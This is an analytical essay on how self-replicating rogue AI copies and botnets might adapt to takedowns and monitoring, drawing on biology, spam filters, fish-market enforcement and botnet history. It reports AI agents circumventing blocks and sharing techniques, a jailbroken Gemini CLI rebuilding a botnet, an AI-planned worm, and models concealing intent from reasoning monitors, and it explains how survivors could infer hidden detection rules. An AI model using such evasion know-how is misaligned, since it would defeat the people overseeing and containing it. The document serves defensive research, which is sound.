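If copies survive a countermeasure, what defenders should do next depends partly on whether those copies were already resistant or adapted in response. Existing resistance is a reason to look for unusual copies before acting again, while quick adaptation is a reason to give copies less time to adapt.

In 1943, Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück used a fluctuation test to determine whether *E. coli* became resistant to a virus through chance mutations before meeting it or through some reaction to the attack. They started many separate populations from a few cells each, let them grow, exposed them all to the virus and counted the survivors in each. The variation in survivor counts between populations, rather than the average count, distinguishes the two explanations.

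Suppose several populations each grow from 1 to 1,024 individuals in ten doublings, and individuals become resistant only on exposure, each with a 1 in 500 chance. Each population then has about two survivors on average. The number of survivors follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean, so the variance is also about two. Nearly every population has between zero and five survivors.

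If resistance arises by chance during growth, an early mutation has many descendants. A mutation at the third doubling leaves 128 resistant individuals, while one at the last doubling leaves only itself. If each individual has a 1 in 5,000 chance of mutating at each doubling, the average is again about two survivors, but the variance is about 200 because most populations have none and a few have many.

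Luria and Delbrück found the second pattern. In one experiment, 11 of 20 separate cultures had no resistant bacteria, while three had 35, 64 and 107. Across all 20, the mean was 11 and the variance was more than 700. Ten samples from one large culture, which should differ only by chance, each had between 13 and 26. The resistant bacteria therefore existed before the virus arrived.

Researchers could run the same test on AI agents in isolated networks, but communication between copies would distort the results. Suppose no copy is resistant in advance, and one discovers a defence after exposure and shares it with the rest of its population. Nearly all of that population survives, and no copies survive in populations where nobody made the discovery. Survivor counts then vary enormously between populations, as if resistance had arisen before exposure. If copies can also send messages between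 populations, one discovery saves them all, and the counts may hardly vary. The test is reliable only if the experimenters block communication within and between populations and count survivors before they replicate.

Software allows a more direct test, because experimenters can save complete snapshots of the copies before applying a countermeasure. They can then restart the survivors' ancestors under the same countermeasure, with their ability to store new lessons switched off. If these ancestors survive more often than other copies saved at the same time, the advantage existed before the countermeasure. If they do no better, the survivors either learned something later or were lucky. Logs that the copies could not alter would help to distinguish learning from luck.

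Researchers also need to check that the population would not have changed without selection. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* included a control that removed and copied agents at random. Accuracy still drifted from 38% to 67%. The change was not statistically significant, but the model that rewrote the instructions may have tended to make them more elaborate. Without the control, an observer could have credited selection with the whole rise to 94% in the market that fined mistakes.

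### An adaptive worm and a six-minute rebuild

Two cases from 2026 are easy to mistake for evolution. In June, researchers, most of them at the University of Toronto, described a computer worm that used an AI model to plan its own spread (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*). In 15 week-long runs on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, the worm spread to an average of 20 machines. The longest chains had seven generations of copies.

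A traditional worm carries a fixed set of attacks, and owners can stop it by repairing the flaws it relies on. This worm instead worked out an approach for each machine. After it had correctly identified a weakness, only 44% of its attempts to take control succeeded, but other copies tried again on machines that had resisted and sometimes succeeded. So copies with identical weights do not always try the same approach, which makes the independence assumption in the worked example a little more plausible.

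The worm adapted by reasoning during each attack. The researchers did not alter the model's weights, and the experiment did not test whether some inherited variants left more descendants than others. There were no active defences, so nothing was removing copies, and every machine had at least one deliberate flaw. In the main runs, the copies also relied on a shared pool of processors for their reasoning. In a separate test of whether a copy could install the model and start running on its own, 69% of 32 attempts succeeded. The worm could modify its own code, which might have supplied heritable variation, but selection also requires other conditions. Müller and colleagues similarly describe other recent demonstrations of self-replication as "not yet a consequence of evolution", although they believe such abilities could make evolution possible.

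The other case is a real crime, in which a Russian-speaking hacker used Google's Gemini, through a command-line tool, to run a botnet of eight computers in a dental clinic. Security software began to block the computers' connections to their control server. On 23 March, the hacker told the AI agent to study a migration guide it had helped to write, and the agent set up a replacement server in six minutes, according to TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise*, a report by the security company Trend Micro's research arm.

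The full recovery took longer than the six minutes: by TrendAI's timeline, all the infected computers were back under control two hours and 40 minutes after the initial instruction. The computers had failed to reconnect at first, and the hacker was away on a break. Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) adds that the agent refused to build a program that would spread by itself.

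The agent was therefore a tool under a person's direction. It was neither rogue nor replicating, so there was no population of agents for selection to act on. The relevant route to adaptation was preserving what an earlier session had learned. Three text files, about five kilobytes in all, held enough knowledge for a new session to restore the operation on another server. Seizing the old server would not have destroyed those files if the hacker had kept them elsewhere. TrendAI advises defenders to expect a quick recovery after a takedown, and to combine removing a server with blocking across the network and continued monitoring for attempts to reconnect.

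## What defensive actions tell the survivors

The hacker in the dental-clinic case rebuilt the botnet because the infected computers had stopped connecting. Most countermeasures give away information this way. When they remove some copies of a rogue AI, the survivors notice or their records show which ones are gone, and the survivors may then change their behavior. There is no rogue AI population to observe, so the evidence comes from spam filters, fish markets and contained tests of AI systems.

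When police seize a server, the remaining copies of the AI keep the weights they had. This differs from training, in which a program scores what a model does and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The remaining copies can learn from the loss only if three conditions hold.

First, survivors have to notice the losses. Suppose 10% of copies vanish every week anyway because programs crash and owners throw out old devices. A group of 100 copies would expect to lose 10 in a week, give or take 3, so two extra removals would not stand out. If 10,000 copies pooled their records, they would expect to lose 1,000, give or take 30, so 200 extra removals would be obvious.

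Survivors also have to work out why a copy disappeared. *Adversarial classification* (2018) gives the example of fraudsters who learn that one huge transaction attracts attention and switch to many small ones. That inference is easy because size is the first thing anyone would suspect. The cause is harder to identify when a copy disappears after doing a dozen unusual things.

Finally, the lesson has to reach other copies. People can pass it on, as the makers of the Conficker worm did when defenders blocked the web addresses it relied on, or AI agents can do it themselves. In late October 2026, researchers at Trajectory Labs gave 80 agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon an impossible task, and the agents tried to get into a website by unauthorised means. The researchers blocked one route after another, but the agents kept finding new ones and set up a message board to trade techniques,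 according to Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni*. The agents did this without any change to the model's weights. However, the blocks removed no agents, so every agent that ran into one could still report it, whereas a copy on a seized server could not.

### One sign at a time, or all together

Suppose copies do eight things that defenders might treat as warning signs, such as sending very large files or scanning the network. The defenders can recognise five of them. The copies do not know which five, or even how many, so at the start any of 256 sets (2⁸, counting the empty one) could be the set the defenders recognise.

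If the defenders act on a different sign each week and shut copies down within minutes of seeing it, the survivors can easily tell why, because the lost copies had all just done the same thing. After five weeks, the survivors know which five behaviours to give up and can carry on with the other three.

The defenders could instead watch quietly for five weeks and then, on a single day, shut down every copy that had shown any of the five signs. The survivors would then learn nothing from the timing. If nearly every copy had done all eight things and the few survivors had done none of them, the survivors could conclude only that at least one of the eight was dangerous, which leaves 255 of the 256 possible combinations.

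The survivors could give up all eight behaviours to be safe, but this would slow their replication. Suppose each copy normally adds 0.3 copies a week, 15% of copies disappear each week for other reasons, and each behaviour they give up cuts replication by a tenth. If they give up only the five dangerous behaviours, each copy adds 0.3 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.18 a week, and the population grows slowly. Giving up all eight reduces this to about 0.13, and the population shrinks.

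This ambiguity is fragile because it depends on the copies having behaved alike. Suppose that each copy had a separate 50% chance of doing each of the eight things. One copy in 32 would then show none of the five signs and survive. Roughly half of the survivors would have done each of the three harmless things, and none would have done any of the other five. By sharing what they had done, they could work out which five things triggered the action about as reliably as after five separate actions. Repeating the combined action would also reduce the ambiguity, since the survivors would by then be trying different things. The reasons for a combined action therefore stay hidden only if it leaves very few survivors, or if the survivors are alike or cannot communicate.

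### Learning a rule from its results

Spam filters provide the longest record of this contest. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, the work on which the 2018 paper of that name builds, treat it as a game between a classifier, which sorts messages into spam and legitimate mail, and an adversary, who alters spam to get it through. Their filter gives each feature of a message, such as the presence of a word, a score:

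log[P(feature | spam) / P(feature | legitimate)]

The filter adds up the word scores and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. In the simplest version of the game, the adversary can add at most 20 words to each message and picks those with the most negative scores, which are the words most typical of legitimate mail.

They tested this on 481 spam messages mixed with 2,412 legitimate ones. The filter missed 94 spam messages before the adversary disguised them, and all 481 afterwards. They then built a filter that accounted for these disguises. For each incoming message, it identified the spam that the adversary could have altered to produce that message, and included the probability of those originals in its calculation. This filter missed 93 spam messages. The defence recovered less when the adversary could swap words for synonyms, where the ordinary filter missed 408 messages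 and the improved one missed 164.

When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting in the word-adding version, the game never settled. After the adversary filled spam with words typical of legitimate mail, the filter stopped counting those words as evidence that a message was legitimate. The adversary then dropped them, they became typical of legitimate mail again, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. Defenders against a rogue AI might see the same cycle if they stopped watching for a warning sign as soon as the AI's copies stopped showing it.

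The adversary in this game knows exactly how the filter works. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called that assumption unrealistic and asked how an adversary could learn enough about a filter to defeat it. They found efficient ways to do so for filters that add up scores.

How quickly an adversary can learn depends partly on which cases the defender declines to decide. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) considers a fraud filter that may send 30% of transactions for review instead of accepting or rejecting them. If the filter picks these at random, an adversary learns nothing about its rule from a review, but if it picks borderline cases, the adversary learns that each reviewed transaction is near the boundary. To reconstruct the boundary with an error of ε, an adversary needs on the order of d/ε responses in the worst case under random review,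 but only d log(1/ε) under borderline review, where d measures how complicated the filter can be. For d = 10 and an error of 1%, that is roughly 1,000 responses against several dozen, ignoring constant factors. The gap disappears if the filter is a single cut-off on a single scale, because the adversary can then find the cut-off just as quickly from acceptances and rejections alone.

Gaikwad finds that borderline review is the better choice against an adversary who already knows the rule, because it stops anything close to the boundary from getting through. Rogue copies could be either kind of adversary, because governments publish their rules on identity checks, which defenders should assume copies can read, while detection thresholds can stay secret for a time. Each response would also hurt a rogue copy more than a fraudster, because a copy that crosses a detection threshold may lose its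 machine, while a fraudster loses little when a bank refuses a payment.

Defenders learn from each round as well. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), attackers devised ways to disguise AI training from a detector, and defenders retrained the detector after each round. It then caught every disguise it had been trained on but was less reliable against new ones. After training on other first-round disguises, it identified unfamiliar ones with 59% to 100% accuracy. By the fifth round, attackers could consult their own copy of the previous detector as they worked, and even after retraining on other disguises from that round, the detector caught only 43% to 87% of unfamiliar ones. A leaked detector is about the worst disclosure possible, because an adversary can test itself against it privately and lose nothing.

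### Predictable and frequent inspections

The best field evidence on enforcement patterns comes from Chilean fish markets. Chile bans the sale of hake each September, when the fish reproduce. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, arranged for the government to vary its inspections at random across 83 groups of market vendors in 2015. Groups were inspected either on a fixed schedule or on changing days, and either once or several times a week. Meanwhile, researchers posing as shoppers tried to buy the illegal fish.

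Fixed schedules became less and less effective as vendors moved their sales to days and markets without inspectors. Surprisingly, frequent inspections worked less well than infrequent ones. Vendors who saw inspectors more often learned sooner how to avoid a fine, for instance by hiding the hake.

Their model explains how this can happen. Let v be the profit from selling hake, Ω the fine, and θ the chance of an inspection as the vendor estimates it. The expected gain is:

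- v − Ωθ from selling openly
- v − Ωθ(1 − g) − c from selling in secret, where c is the cost of hiding the fish and g is the chance that hiding it works

Every inspection raises θ, which discourages selling, but also raises g, which encourages it. In the simulation formula, g is about 1% after four inspections, 35% after six and 69% after eight. A vendor inspected in half of all periods reaches six inspections after about 12 periods, and one inspected in 30% of them after about 20. Around then, the vendors inspected more often sell more for a while. Later they sell less than the others, because both groups have learned nearly all they can and differ only in their risk of a fine.

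Holding back is therefore a short-run tactic. Defenders who expected to be ready for a decisive action within weeks would have some reason to avoid small, frequent actions until then, but defenders facing years of routine enforcement would have much less. The case for holding back is also weaker against copies than against vendors. A fined vendor returns to the stall having learned something, but a removed copy does not return, so a population whose copies keep no shared records learns less from frequent removals.

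### The price of delay and secrecy

During five weeks of quiet watching, a thousand copies that double every two weeks become almost 5,700 and continue to do whatever harm they were doing. If a cloud company keeps a warning sign to itself, its competitors cannot look for it, and the copies can move to the competitors' machines. Honest customers who lose their accounts by mistake cannot easily challenge a rule that nobody will explain.

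Defenders can also act at once but conceal that they have acted. Nozzle's *Google Plays Dumb* accuses Google of doing this to rank trackers, the automated services that record where websites appear in its search results. Instead of blocking them, Google allegedly returns a normal-looking page with results for only one word of the query. A search for "easy strawberry jam", for example, brings up pages about the television series *Easy*. Nozzle, which has a stake because it sells rank tracking, analyzed 248 million result pages and says that the practice came and went from March 2026 and affected up to two fifths of result pages a day from mid-September. Concealment is harder against a population that can pool records on this scale.

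Many measures do not need secrecy. A copy that knows why its stolen password stopped working still cannot log in with it. In Chile, the government also used letters and posters to ask consumers not to buy hake in September. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak found this almost as cost-effective as inspections, and it gave vendors no inspection routine to study. Public advice to replace default passwords would likewise give copies no routine to study. Defenders would do best to publicise such measures early and keep secret only the detection rules, which copies could evade if they knew them.

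### Evidence from penalties in training

Penalising a behaviour during training can teach a model to hide it. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that penalising "bad thoughts" in models' written reasoning left most of the misbehaviour in place and led models to conceal their intent. Google's policy is to avoid using its monitors' output as a training signal, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*.

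A rogue AI population under pressure might also learn to hide, but OpenAI's result does not establish that it would. In training, a penalty directly follows the behaviour, the process repeats many times, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch of attempts. A dispersed population would get a few late and ambiguous signals, and its weights would not change unless the copies ran their own training.

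Information alone may have a much smaller effect. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports tests from early 2026 in which researchers asked models to control how they wrote their reasoning, for example by avoiding a certain word. Telling the models that they were being monitored, without changing their weights, improved their success rate by at most four percentage points. Those models are now old, and according to thezvi, Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, though it then does worse on hard tasks.

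A population of capable copies could learn faster than training does in one respect, because training usually needs many examples, while an agent that can reason may work out the cause of a failure from one. The agents in the Trajectory Labs test seem to have done this with each new block. Researchers could study how well agents learn this way from the loss of other agents by running a similar test in an isolated environment, removing agents instead of blocking them and varying how much the remaining agents can see.

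## What botnet takedowns show about partial and coordinated action

The makers of the Conficker worm lost web addresses to defenders, as did other criminals before and after them. Since at least 2008, police and security companies have tried to disable botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices that an operator controls remotely, sometimes step by step and sometimes everywhere on one day. Their record is only an analogy for rogue AI, but it comes from real events rather than a model or a laboratory culture.

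An infected device, or bot, does little until it receives instructions. In the simplest design, every bot contacts the same command server. Andriesse's *Anatomy of a Massive P2P Botnet Takedown* describes how operators made botnets harder to disrupt, first by adding spare servers and then by letting bots pass commands to one another. A botnet whose bots relay commands this way is called peer-to-peer, and it has no central server to seize.

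In a takedown, defenders may confiscate servers, arrest operators or persuade internet companies to disconnect the servers. They may also use sinkholing, which redirects the web addresses that bots look up so that they lead to a server the defenders control. These actions break the link between the operator and the bots, but the malicious program usually stays on the devices, so an operator who finds another way to reach them can regain control of the botnet.

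### Conficker

Conficker appeared on 21 November 2008 and infected Windows computers whose owners had not installed a patch Microsoft had issued four weeks earlier. Each day, every infected computer generated the same list of 250 web addresses and tried them all. The author needed to register only one of them to reach the whole botnet, so defenders had to block all 250. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) and *Conficker Working Group* (The Rendon Group, 2011) document what followed.

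| Date | Defenders' measures | The author's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2008 | Cut off an online file that the worm used to work out where computers were | Version B (29 December) carried the file in its own code, and also spread by USB stick |
| February 2009 | Companies that manage web addresses agreed to block the daily list (3 February), and Microsoft announced the joint effort (12 February) | A revised version B (16 February) could receive updates without looking up an address |
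| March 2009 | Kept blocking, but slipped twice | Version C could generate 50,000 addresses a day and let infected computers update one another |
| April 2009 | Asked more than 100 address registries around the world to block the longer list | Version E (7 April) installed fake antivirus software, and removed itself on 3 May |

The two slips in March let the author move nearly a million computers to version C.

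A computer with version C tried only 500 of the 50,000 addresses each day, but the longer list still made defenders' small errors much more serious. If defenders blocked each address with 99.9% reliability, they would miss at least one on about 22% of days with a list of 250, but about 50 every day with a list of 50,000. If the author registered all the missed addresses each day, about 39% of the infected computers would find one within a day, and 97% within a week.

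The partial measure very probably caused this adaptation. Version B appeared four days after Microsoft's announcement, and the changes in version C are exactly those needed to evade blocking. Analysts at the research institute SRI International, quoted by Piscitello, called version C "a direct retort" to the defenders. But the worm's author also improved things that nobody had attacked. Version B included an encryption method that researchers had published less than three months earlier. So the author would probably have kept improving the worm anyway, though perhaps not in the same ways.

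If every registry had blocked every address, the longer list would have been useless, but peer-to-peer updating would still have worked. That makes peer-to-peer updating a stepping-stone adaptation. Some members of the working group suspected that the long list was a decoy, meant to exhaust them while the actual updates went through the peer-to-peer channel.

By the working group's account, blocking nevertheless achieved its main aim of keeping the author from regaining control of the botnet, and the author eventually abandoned it. The group's biggest failure was in cleaning infected computers. A year after the worm's release, between 5 and 13 million computers still had version A or B. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found nearly a million infected machines after six years. It compared 62 countries and found no visible benefit from national centres that help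 owners clean their computers.

Version C was the most sophisticated of the long-lived versions, but it declined while the older ones held steady. The number of internet addresses showing signs of it fell from over a million in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 that December. Its main improvements protected the author's link to infected computers, which didn't help the infection survive when owners replaced their machines.

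### Botnets that came back

A botnet can return after a takedown without having adapted to it. Srizbi, one of the largest senders of spam in 2008, lost its control servers when internet providers cut off McColo, the company that hosted them. The security firm FireEye then registered the addresses that infected computers would try next. FireEye stopped after about two weeks, when the money ran out, and the operators took the botnet back (The Rendon Group). The bots could already look for new addresses before the takedown, so this ability resembles standing variation more than a response to pressure.

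The same doubt applies to Emotet, which authorities seized in January 2021 and which was active again that November. In those ten months, people who still had the code could have redesigned the botnet or just set up new servers. The dates alone don't show which happened, or whether a more complete seizure would have prevented Emotet's return.

GameOver Zeus, a peer-to-peer botnet, survived earlier attempts before authorities and companies disrupted it in 2014. eWeek's 2015 article *Joint International Effort Disrupts Beebone Botnet* listed the disruption among successful takedowns, while Asghari and colleagues called the attempt to sinkhole the botnet more of a "tug of war" than a definitive action. They also found machines infected with both GameOver Zeus and Conficker, so a computer left uncleaned after one takedown may be easy for the next botnet to infect.

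Asghari and colleagues think that operators have responded to successful takedowns by making their botnets increasingly resilient. A study of 45 botnets, reported by The Register (2013), found that those with a backup channel withstood takedowns far better. Neither source shows that partial takedowns led to the more resilient designs. Operators of other botnets would learn just as much from a complete takedown, and peer-to-peer control obviously appeals to anyone who expects a takedown attempt.

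Sality, another peer-to-peer botnet, lasted 23 years. Its design had let it escape any system-wide disruption, according to Kapko (2026), *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*. The operation that ended it, announced in September 2026, hit the peer-to-peer network and its supporting web addresses together, according to CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades*. In 2009, Conficker's defenders could block addresses but not the channel between infected computers. Sality was also a smaller job than Conficker, with a little over 15,000 infected machines by the count in Markovic (2026), *Global sinkhole operation ends Sality botnet's 23-year run*, and defenders still had to find and clean them.

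### Devices freed for a rival

On 6 August 2025, investigators searched the home of an Oregon man whom prosecutors accuse of running Rapper Bot, a botnet of video recorders and routers. Customers paid to use it for denial-of-service attacks, which knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. The botnet had 65,000 to 95,000 devices, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Oregon man charged with administering "Rapper Bot" DDoS-for-hire Botnet*. The Defense Criminal Investigative Service, a Pentagon agency, took control of it, and security companies reported no further attacks from it up to 19 August, when the Justice Department announced the charges.

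Mint, which credits the operation to the FBI, reports that the takedown freed as many as 95,000 devices, many of which can belong to only one botnet at a time. Damian Menscher, an engineer at Google, described a scramble for them in which a rival botnet, Aisuru, seized more than a quarter. On 1 September, the network company Cloudflare reported a record attack of 11.5 trillion bits a second, whereas Rapper Bot's attacks had commonly measured two to three trillion.

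This looks like competitive release, with the devices as the scarce resource, but the takedown explains only a little of Aisuru's later success. Aisuru was already setting records by the middle of 2025, before the search in Oregon, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026). In October, Aisuru's operators used Aisuru to start Kimwolf, which grew to more than two million devices. The captured quarter of the 95,000 devices, about 24,000, would equal only about 1% of that total.

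Kimwolf grew so large because it spread in a new way. It got into home networks through residential proxies, services that route customers' internet traffic through household devices, and most of the devices it infected were off-brand Android televisions and set-top boxes (The Hacker News' *DoJ Disrupts 3 Million-Device IoT Botnets* (2026)). The Rapper Bot takedown neither created that route nor made it easier to find. In November 2025, Kimwolf and a related botnet produced an attack of 31.4 trillion bits a second that lasted 35 seconds.

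Defenders then acted in stages. On 2 January 2026, the security firm Synthient disclosed the flaw that Kimwolf exploited, which slowed the botnet somewhat. Other botnet operators copied Kimwolf's method and began competing for the same devices. On 19 March, American authorities seized web addresses and virtual servers belonging to Aisuru, Kimwolf and two competitors, JackSkid and Mossad, while police in Canada and Germany pursued the suspected operators. Together, the four botnets had infected more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man accused of building and running Kimwolf (KrebsOnSecurity).

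Disrupting four rival botnets on the same day is a sensible way to handle freed devices, because none of the four could easily take over what the others lost, but it does not stop a fifth botnet from doing so. The stated aim of the March action was to cut communications and prevent new infections, and the department did not say that anyone had cleaned the three million devices. The equivalent precaution against a rogue AI would be to act against several lineages together and repair the machines they had occupied.

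### Whether takedowns last

The most systematic comparison is *Analyzing and Modeling Longitudinal Security Data*, by Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues. They used ten years of data, covering 127 billion messages, from a spam trap, a set of unused email addresses that therefore receive only spam. For each of 260 internet providers in 60 countries, they divided the number of IP addresses sending spam by the number of customers. They then used a statistical model to predict each week's ratio from the previous week's ratio and factors such as national income.

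To measure the effect of a takedown, they added a separate term to the model for the week it happened and for each of the next six weeks. Since the model works with logarithms, the total proportional change is:

exp(β₀ + β₁ + … + β₆) − 1

where βⱼ is the estimated effect j weeks after the takedown. Of 12 takedowns, six reduced spam in the first week:

| Takedown | Main method | Change in first week | Change over six weeks |
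|---|---|---|---|
| McColo, 2008 | Cut communications | −17% | +45% |
| Bredolab, 2010 | Seizure and arrest | −12% | −17% |
| Rustock, 2011 | Seizure | −20% | −14% |
| Coreflood, 2011 | Cut communications | −7% | +14% |
| Grum, 2012 | Cut communications | −11% | +49% |
| Virut, 2013 | Cut communications | −22% | +114% |

Only three of the 12 takedowns, those of Bredolab, Rustock and Waledac, were followed by less spam over the full period, and for Waledac the drop was just 3.5%. Bredolab and Rustock were also the only two in which authorities physically confiscated equipment. If the method made no difference, there would be a 1-in-22 chance of both being among the three successes. This suggests that confiscation helps, but the researchers noticed the pattern only after seeing the results, and police may be able to confiscate equipment only from botnets that are weak in other ways.

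The increases are even harder to interpret. The model attributes to a takedown anything else unusual that happened worldwide in those weeks, so the 114% increase after Virut does not show that the takedown more than doubled spam. For Bredolab, Coreflood and Grum, another takedown or shutdown fell within the same six weeks, so the figures combine the effects of both. Sources also disagree about McColo. eWeek reports that spam fell by nearly three-quarters and stayed low for months. Edwards and colleagues' data came from a single spam trap, which may have missed much of the spam that disappeared.

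*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) tracked websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, many of which do not use botnets. In December 2022, police seized 49 web addresses belonging to the largest sellers, taking half the market offline. Over half of the seized sites returned, typically within a day, but attacks worldwide still fell by 20% to 40%. In May 2023, police seized 13 more addresses. All of these sites returned, typically within two days, and the effect on attacks was minimal. Across all the data, no effect lasted longer than about six weeks.

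The first seizure had a strong effect and the second had a weak one, which is consistent with adaptation to repeated pressure. But the second seizure was also about a quarter the size of the first, which could explain the difference by itself. The least determined sellers may also have already left, leaving a hardier group even if no one had adapted. The sites that returned had 80% to 90% fewer visitors than before. Discussions in criminal forums suggested that the repeated actions had made customers feel less safe and driven some sellers out of business. So a series of partial actions can weaken a market even when the number of attacks recovers.

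### Before and after is not cause and effect

Researchers need to know what operators were doing before a takedown to attribute an adaptation to it. In *Marked for Disruption*, Ife, Shen and colleagues (2021) had that information for three malware operations that authorities targeted in late 2015, because they followed downloads on the computers of 12 million users of Symantec's security products for a year.

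- Dridex, which stole banking details, grew during a two-month sinkholing campaign and declined later. This was the second or third action against it in as many months, so its operators may have expanded because they expected more disruption.
- Dorkbot, a worm, barely changed apart from a brief dip. It moved its downloads from one country's servers to another's, which looks like evasion, but it had started doing so before the takedown.
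- Upatre, a program that installed other malware, fell sharply after Russian police arrested operators of a botnet it supplied. Five months later it switched from email services to large numbers of machine-generated web addresses.

If the data had begun on the day of each takedown, Dorkbot's movements would have looked like a response. Upatre's switch could be a response, but five months is a long time for a malware operation. Ife and colleagues say they can only speculate about causes. Their results also show how timing can make a takedown look more effective than it was. Upatre's activity had been rising quickly until the arrests, and an operation at an unusual peak will often decline even without police action.

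The choice of cases also distorts the evidence. Suppose authorities take down 100 botnets, of which 70 never return, 20 return unchanged and 10 return with a better design. Analysts who study the botnets still active several years later will mostly find those 10, and may conclude that takedowns make botnets more resistant. But they would find the same thing if those 10 had had the better design from the start. Sality, for example, is famous because it survived for 23 years, and a similar botnet that fell apart after six months would have drawn little attention.

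Ife and colleagues list survivorship bias as a weakness of their study, because some kinds of botnet are more likely than others to be targeted. The bias can also make takedowns look more successful than they are, because authorities announce an operation on the day it succeeds, while a botnet's later recovery attracts less attention. According to *Revisiting Takedowns* (2014), USENIX's announcement of a discussion among specialists, the press had celebrated short-term gains even though only a handful of operations could be objectively judged successes.

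A fair test would compare similar botnets that authorities disrupted completely, partly or not at all. The spam study comes closest. Most of the takedowns it covers were partial, and most botnets or their competitors recovered. This suggests that the effects of incomplete action rarely last. It gives much less support to the stronger claim that incomplete action makes the next attempt harder. Only Conficker provides good evidence for that claim, and defenders kept the advantage even in that case.

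### Where the analogy breaks down

In all of these cases, people did the adapting. Conficker's author noticed that addresses were failing, invented a new channel, and then had to get the new version past the defenders to the old bots. In a rogue AI population, each copy might be able to devise its own response, so defenders would not have this bottleneck to protect them. The six-minute server rebuild in the dental-clinic case gives some idea of how much faster an AI can do the work, even with a person in charge.

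Botnet operators can also be arrested, or lose interest or nerve. The search in Oregon stopped Rapper Bot's attacks because one accused operator was within reach of law enforcement. Conficker's author abandoned a botnet of several million machines, possibly frightened off by the attention. Arrests don't always work, and the spam study found that spam increased after one takedown that relied on arrests alone. But police could not arrest a rogue AI that had no human operator, and there is no particular reason to expect it to become frightened or bored.

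Botnet operators want money, so defenders can also disrupt their payments. When PayPal closed the accounts of denial-of-service sellers in 2017, the sellers' income fell sharply and they moved to cryptocurrency (Vu and colleagues). After Visa tightened its rules for merchants, spammers struggled to take card payments, and Edwards and colleagues suggest that this may explain a lasting decline in spam from mid-2012. A rogue AI would be vulnerable to this kind of disruption only if it paid for its computing power. Copies on hijacked machines would not need to pay, and might persist without making anyone a profit.

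The most important difference between botnets and rogue AI may be what happens to infected machines after a takedown. A bot that has lost its operator is mostly harmless, which is why a million leftover Conficker infections caused so little alarm. A full copy of a rogue AI needs no operator and would keep running. Defenders would have to clean the infected machines promptly as well as break the chain of command, and cleaning is the part of a takedown they have done worst. The two cases are more alike if, as Michael Bailey expects, most infected devices would hold only a small program that does nothing without the machines that run the model.

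Botnet programs are small and run on almost anything, so a botnet that loses 95,000 video recorders can try to infect other devices. A rogue AI would lack this advantage for as long as capable models need powerful hardware.

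## Critical population size and the case for acting early

Disrupting the Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets and their two rivals would have been a far smaller job when they had infected a few hundred devices instead of three million. The same would hold for a rogue AI, because its copies would keep multiplying while defenders prepared. This is the main argument for acting early and with force. A newer and less certain argument is that copies which depend on cooperation may have a critical population size, below which they might die out even if defenders don't reach every copy. Both arguments come from models, with some support from campaigns against invasive species.

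### What a delay costs

A population that doubles every T days becomes 2^(t/T) times as large in t days. A month's delay can therefore mean anything from twice as many copies to a thousand times as many:

| Doubling time | After 7 days | After 30 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 5 times | 1,024 times | A billion times |
| 2 weeks | 1.4 times | 4.4 times | 86 times |
| 30 days | 1.2 times | 2 times | 8 times |

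Nobody has measured a doubling time for AI copies outside a laboratory. Three days is not extreme compared with the chain that Air and colleagues ran, in which each new copy took about 54 minutes. If each copy tried to replicate once an hour and only 1% of attempts succeeded, the number of copies would double about every three days, provided nothing removed them. But the researchers supplied the targets in that experiment, and a copy outside the laboratory might spend most of its time looking for them.

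Delay also makes a strike less likely to remove every copy. Suppose defenders have a 99% chance of removing any given copy. If there are 100 copies, they have a 37% chance of removing them all. If they wait 30 days while the copies double every three days, there will be 102,400 copies, and about 1,000 will survive the same strike.

This argument favors acting early, but it supports overwhelming action only if defenders have prepared it in advance. If they spend those 30 days assembling a stronger strike, the share of copies it misses must be about 1,000 times smaller to leave the same number of survivors. A measure that misses one copy in ten today leaves about as many survivors as one that misses one in 10,000 a month from now.

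The billionfold increase in the table is impossible because suitable machines would run out. If 100 copies could reach 20,000 machines, they would need at least 23 days to fill them. After that, the number of copies would grow very little if defenders took another week to prepare, though the harm would continue. Acting quickly matters most before the machines fill up, but defenders may not discover the copies until afterward.

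Campaigns against invasive species are consistent with this. Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues (2012), in *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns*, compared 173 attempts to eradicate insects and other invertebrates, plants and plant diseases. About half succeeded. The success rate was 67% for infestations smaller than 4,905 hectares and 33% for larger ones. Among the larger ones, the rate was 47% when the campaign began within 11 months of someone noticing the infestation, and 15% when it began later.

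The effect of size is better supported than the effect of speed. An algorithm picked both cut-offs from the data, and in an earlier analysis of 136 campaigns the same team found that only the extent of the infestation was significantly related to success. They also counted campaigns still under way in 2009 as failures, which probably lowers the success rate for large infestations, since these take longer to clear.

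Shrinking a population is much easier than eliminating it. Valliere, Parra and Algiers (2026), in *Management inputs, site conditions, and fire history shape outcomes*, resurveyed 279 plant infestations that staff had treated over nearly twenty years in a Californian park. About 86% had shrunk, but only 23% were gone, and infestations that started larger were less likely to be eradicated. Defenders who had to find every copy of a rogue AI could expect similar difficulty, which is why a critical population size would be useful to them.

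### How cooperation creates a threshold

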